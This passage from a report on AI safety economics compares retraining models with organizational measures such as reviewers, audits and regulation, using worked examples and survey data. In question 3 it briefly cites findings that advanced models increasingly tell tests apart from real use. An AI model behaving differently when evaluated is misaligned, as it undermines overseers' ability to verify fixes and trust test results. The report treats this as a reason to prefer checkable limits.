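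More capable models will probably make alignment more important, because they can find flaws faster and do more damage before anyone reacts, but organizations will matter no less. Feakins and colleagues suggest that more capable systems need safer organizations, whereas some researchers treat organizational culture as relevant mainly to the safety of less capable systems. If a company cannot show either that a model is well aligned or that its controls would hold, its safest option is not to run the model, and only people with the authority to refuse can make that choice.

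## Dividing resources between model fixes and organizational measures

An organization that keeps running a system after an incident has limited money and staff time to make it safer. It has to decide where the next $10,000, or the next month of an engineer's time, would prevent the most harm, and it can do this without settling whether AI safety is mainly a technical or an organizational matter. The answer can change once it has spent that money or time.

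### Remedies that replace each other

Suppose the organization in the earlier example uses its system 10,000 times a year, with 500 errors and 200 harms. Retraining would cut the error rate from 5% to 3% and cost $80,000. Extra reviewers would raise the catch rate from 60% to 80% and cost $50,000 a year. The harm equation gives these results for the first year:

| Remedy | Harms left | Harms it prevents | Cost per harm prevented |
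|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining alone | 120 | 80 | $1,000 |
| Reviewers alone | 100 | 100 | $500 |
| Retraining, with the reviewers already in place | 60 | 40 | $2,000 |
| Reviewers, with the retrained model already in place | 60 | 60 | $833 |

Model fixes and organizational measures prevent some of the same harms, so each is worth less once the other works. Economists call such remedies substitutes. If the organization will pay up to $1,500 to prevent each harm, either remedy is worth buying on its own. But once it has hired the reviewers, it should spend the $80,000 for the model fix on something else.

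The table assumes that reviewers stay equally careful as the model improves. If they are likely to become less careful, some of the retraining budget may be better spent on keeping them attentive.

### Remedies that depend on each other

Suppose instead that the organization hires no reviewers, and only half of its users install the retrained model. Their half of the uses leads to 60 harms and the other half to 100, so 160 harms remain. Retraining prevents 40 harms instead of 80, and getting the remaining users to install the new version would prevent the other 40.

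harms prevented = share of uses on the new version × harms prevented if everyone installs it

The two terms multiply, so improving one raises the value of improving the other. Economists call such remedies complements. With an error rate of 3%, each extra 10 percentage points of adoption prevents 8 harms. With an error rate of 1%, the same increase would prevent 16. More than 100 organizations were still running the first version of Epic's sepsis model nearly three years after its replacement came out, so helping them switch might have achieved more than further work on the algorithm.

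An organization can tell whether model fixes and organizational measures are substitutes or complements by reviewing recent incidents and asking what each remedy would have done without the other. If either would have prevented the harm alone, they are substitutes, and the organization should start with the one that prevents more harm per dollar. If one would have achieved nothing without the other, as when nobody answers an alert or no engineer reads an incident report, they are complements, and money should go to whichever is limiting the other.

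### Six questions to ask after an incident

Few organizations will have reliable figures for every remedy soon after an incident. Six questions can narrow the choice.

1. Is the failure the same everywhere? If error rates are similar at every site, the shared model is the likely cause. If one site does much worse, its data, settings or staff deserve attention first.
2. Is the rule itself wrong? If the software did exactly what its owner intended and the result was still unlawful or unfair, a more accurate model will not solve the problem, as with Robodebt.
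3. Can anyone verify the fix? A replay test may be enough for a simple failure. It is less convincing for advanced models, which according to Bengio and colleagues now more often distinguish tests from real use. A limit on what the system can do is then easier to check than a change in its behavior.
4. Who can act fastest? At 200 harms a year, waiting ten weeks for a retrained model means about 38 more. A user can often suspend the system the same day. A developer may be able to restore an earlier version almost as quickly. The Chinese developer Z.ai reported in a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) that it had tested its ability to do this worldwide within 12 hours.
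5. Does the measure decay? The organization pays its reviewers every year but pays for retraining once. If the retrained model stays in use for two years, it prevents 160 harms at $500 each, the same price as the reviewers. If the developer replaces it after six months, the price is $2,000.
6. How severe is the worst case? A 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of poisoning 5,000 people averages five victims a year, but nobody can learn from small failures along the way. By the rule of three, it would take 3,000 years of safe operation to show that the risk was no higher than that. Here it makes sense to pay for two remedies that do the same job, in case one fails.

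The table applies these questions to three invented incidents. In the first, an AI note-taker used by 300 clinics leaves drug allergies out of patients' records. In the second, a university fails every student whose essay an AI detector flags. In the third, an AI agent at a water plant tries to add too much chlorine, and an operator stops it.

| Question | Missing allergies | Failed students | Chlorine dose |
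|---|---|---|---|
| Same everywhere? | Yes, at all 300 clinics | No, other universities ask for more evidence | Unknown, since few plants use the agent |
| Rule wrong? | No | Yes, a flag is not proof | No |
| Fix verifiable? | Yes, by replaying recorded visits | Yes, by auditing decisions | Retraining no, a limit on the pump yes |
| Who is fastest? | Clinics, by asking patients again | The university, by suspending the rule | The plant, by switching to manual control |
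| Decay? | Staff will tire of asking | Staff may drift back to trusting flags | The limit lasts if engineers maintain it |
| Worst case? | A fatal reaction | A wrongful expulsion | Mass poisoning |

Most of the money for the note-taker should go to retraining it and getting all 300 clinics to install the new version, with the clinics' own checks as a stopgap. At the university, a better detector would help only a little. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of 10,000 honest essays, 100 innocent students fail, and 50 would still fail if the error rate were halved. Requiring other evidence and a hearing could protect nearly all of them and would mostly take staff time. The water plant should first fit a physical limit on the pump, then add a separate alarm, even if the alarm looks like poor value on average. Retraining the agent can come later.

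### What developers and users spend

No major developer appears to publish how it divides its safety budget between model fixes and organizational measures. The available figures are much cruder. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column, estimated how many people at leading AI companies work on safety. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, the total was about 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI. The count depends on who qualifies as safety staff, and it doesn't separate people who retrain models from people who investigate incidents.

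Financial data don't show safety spending separately either. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 expenses at $9.7 billion, made up of $4.1 billion for research and development computing, $2.7 billion for computing to serve customers and $2.9 billion for staff. If 3.4% of the staff budget went to safety, that would be about $100 million, or 1% of all expenses. Anthropic's real share could be much higher, and this figure excludes the computing that safety researchers use.

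Some money also comes from outside the companies' budgets. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", which includes independent testing, industry standards and safety research. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the foundation would invest at least $1 billion of this by March 2027, but did not say how much of that would go to resilience.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the published safety plans of 12 developers, gives a better idea of where those plans are thin. The median score for measures to reduce risk was 21%, and scores ranged from 5% for xAI to 41% for Anthropic. No developer proved that its safeguards were sufficient to meet its own thresholds. Nine of the 12 scored 10% or less on monitoring for new kinds of risk after release. A developer that copied the best practice of its peers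 on every point would score 54%, so some improvements need no new research. The scores cover only written plans, and companies' actual practice may be better or worse.

Companies that build products on other people's models, by contrast, often seem to check safety inadequately when they choose a model, which is when switching to a safer one is easiest. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 18 such developers and surveyed 86. Most knew about the safety problems, and they blamed the inadequate checks on poor documentation and a lack of concrete guidance. The interviews may overstate how careful developers are, since only 13 of the 667 people the researchers contacted through the model-sharing platform Hugging Face took part.

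Published prices for local validation and outside audits are hard to find, but the staff time is substantial, as Mass General Brigham's five months of silent testing showed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that developers' public accounts of outside audits vary widely and often give little detail about the methods, so a hospital or city can't easily tell which tests it would be paying to repeat.

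### How experts rank the remedies

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 measures that developers could take. The experts favored two organizational measures somewhat more than a common model fix.

| Measure | Experts who agreed that it would work, depending on the risk |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
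| Audits by outside parties | 62–87% |
| Filtering a model's inputs and outputs | 51–84% |

The ranges overlap considerably, so the ranking is uncertain. The experts also assumed that companies would carry out each measure well, and they did not consider cost. Only 7.9% of them worked in industry. Some measures ranked lower when experts chose a combination than when they rated each measure separately, which suggests that the experts saw some measures as substitutes.

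Reporting and audits reduce harm only if somebody acts on the results, so the experts who rated them highly were assuming that somebody would. This assumption matters because information-gathering is already popular. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) found that testing and auditing was the most common type of measure in 13 documents proposing ways to reduce AI risk, with 127 proposals (15% of the total). Whistleblower protection and staged release were among the least common. In the press-based records that Popchanovska and colleagues classified, investigations were more common than restrictions on a system or its use, which appeared in 20% to 25% of records, depending on the database. An organization that already has many unread findings should probably spend any additional money on acting on them.

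*Expert Survey* (2025), a newer survey, comes closer to measuring where extra effort would be useful. It multiplied each research topic's importance by its tractability, each rated out of 5. Monitoring of AI agents scored 4.67 × 4.22, or 19.7 out of 25. Six of the ten highest-ranked topics were about better tests for dangerous capabilities. However, the score leaves out how much funding a topic already receives, and the survey ranks research topics rather than remedies an organization could adopt today.

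### Developers or the people who see the harm

A foundation or government has to choose which organizations to fund as well as which remedies. The main argument for funding developers is that retraining costs less per harm prevented when many organizations share a model. If 100 organizations like the one in the example share a model, the same $80,000 of retraining prevents 8,000 harms, at $10 each. If only half of them install the retrained model, the cost rises to $20 per harm. Reviewers still cost $500 per harm prevented, because every organization has to hire its own.

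Experts broadly agree that developers should bear much of the responsibility for AI risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks. The experts rated responsibility and vulnerability from 1 to 5. The median responsibility rating for developers of general-purpose AI was 4 or 5 on nearly every risk, and the ratings for regulators and governments were about the same. People affected by AI mostly got 2 or 3 for responsibility but 4 or 5 for vulnerability. Saeri and colleagues argue that measures taken by users would come too late or be too small to prevent the most severe harms. They did not ask the experts which remedies work.

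But Saeri and colleagues also explain why developers may not use extra resources well. A company that slows down for safety bears the whole burden, while other people get most of the benefit. Developers also can't see many local failures. At the water plant and the university, the people on site had information that the developer lacked.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show that putting all the pressure on users can make matters worse. A developer builds some safety into a general AI model, then a specialist company adapts it and can add more. Customers pay more for safer products, and the two companies share the revenue. Suppose each company's profit equals the product's final safety level minus the square of the safety that company added.

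| Legal minimum | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 for the final product only | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 for the developer, 1.2 for the final product | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

With no rule, each company earns most by adding 0.5. Under the weak rule for the final product, the developer can add nothing, because it knows that the specialist must reach 0.9 anyway and that the specialist will still make a small profit. The product ends up less safe than without the rule. Minimums for both companies make it safer and raise both profits. This is theory, and nobody has measured how often developers cut their own safety work in response to such rules. Still, it gives regulators a good reason not to place duties only on hospitals, employers and other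 users.

When many users share a defect, developers should usually pay for the repair, since they sell the product and can repair it most cheaply. Public and charitable money would then do more good if it went to users and regulators, who have less money and whose reports help developers find what to repair. A small clinic could use a grant to test the note-taker on its own patients, report the missing allergies and install the new version. Regulators need enough staff to follow up such reports, because a developer that loses nothing from the harm may otherwise leave the defect unrepaired.
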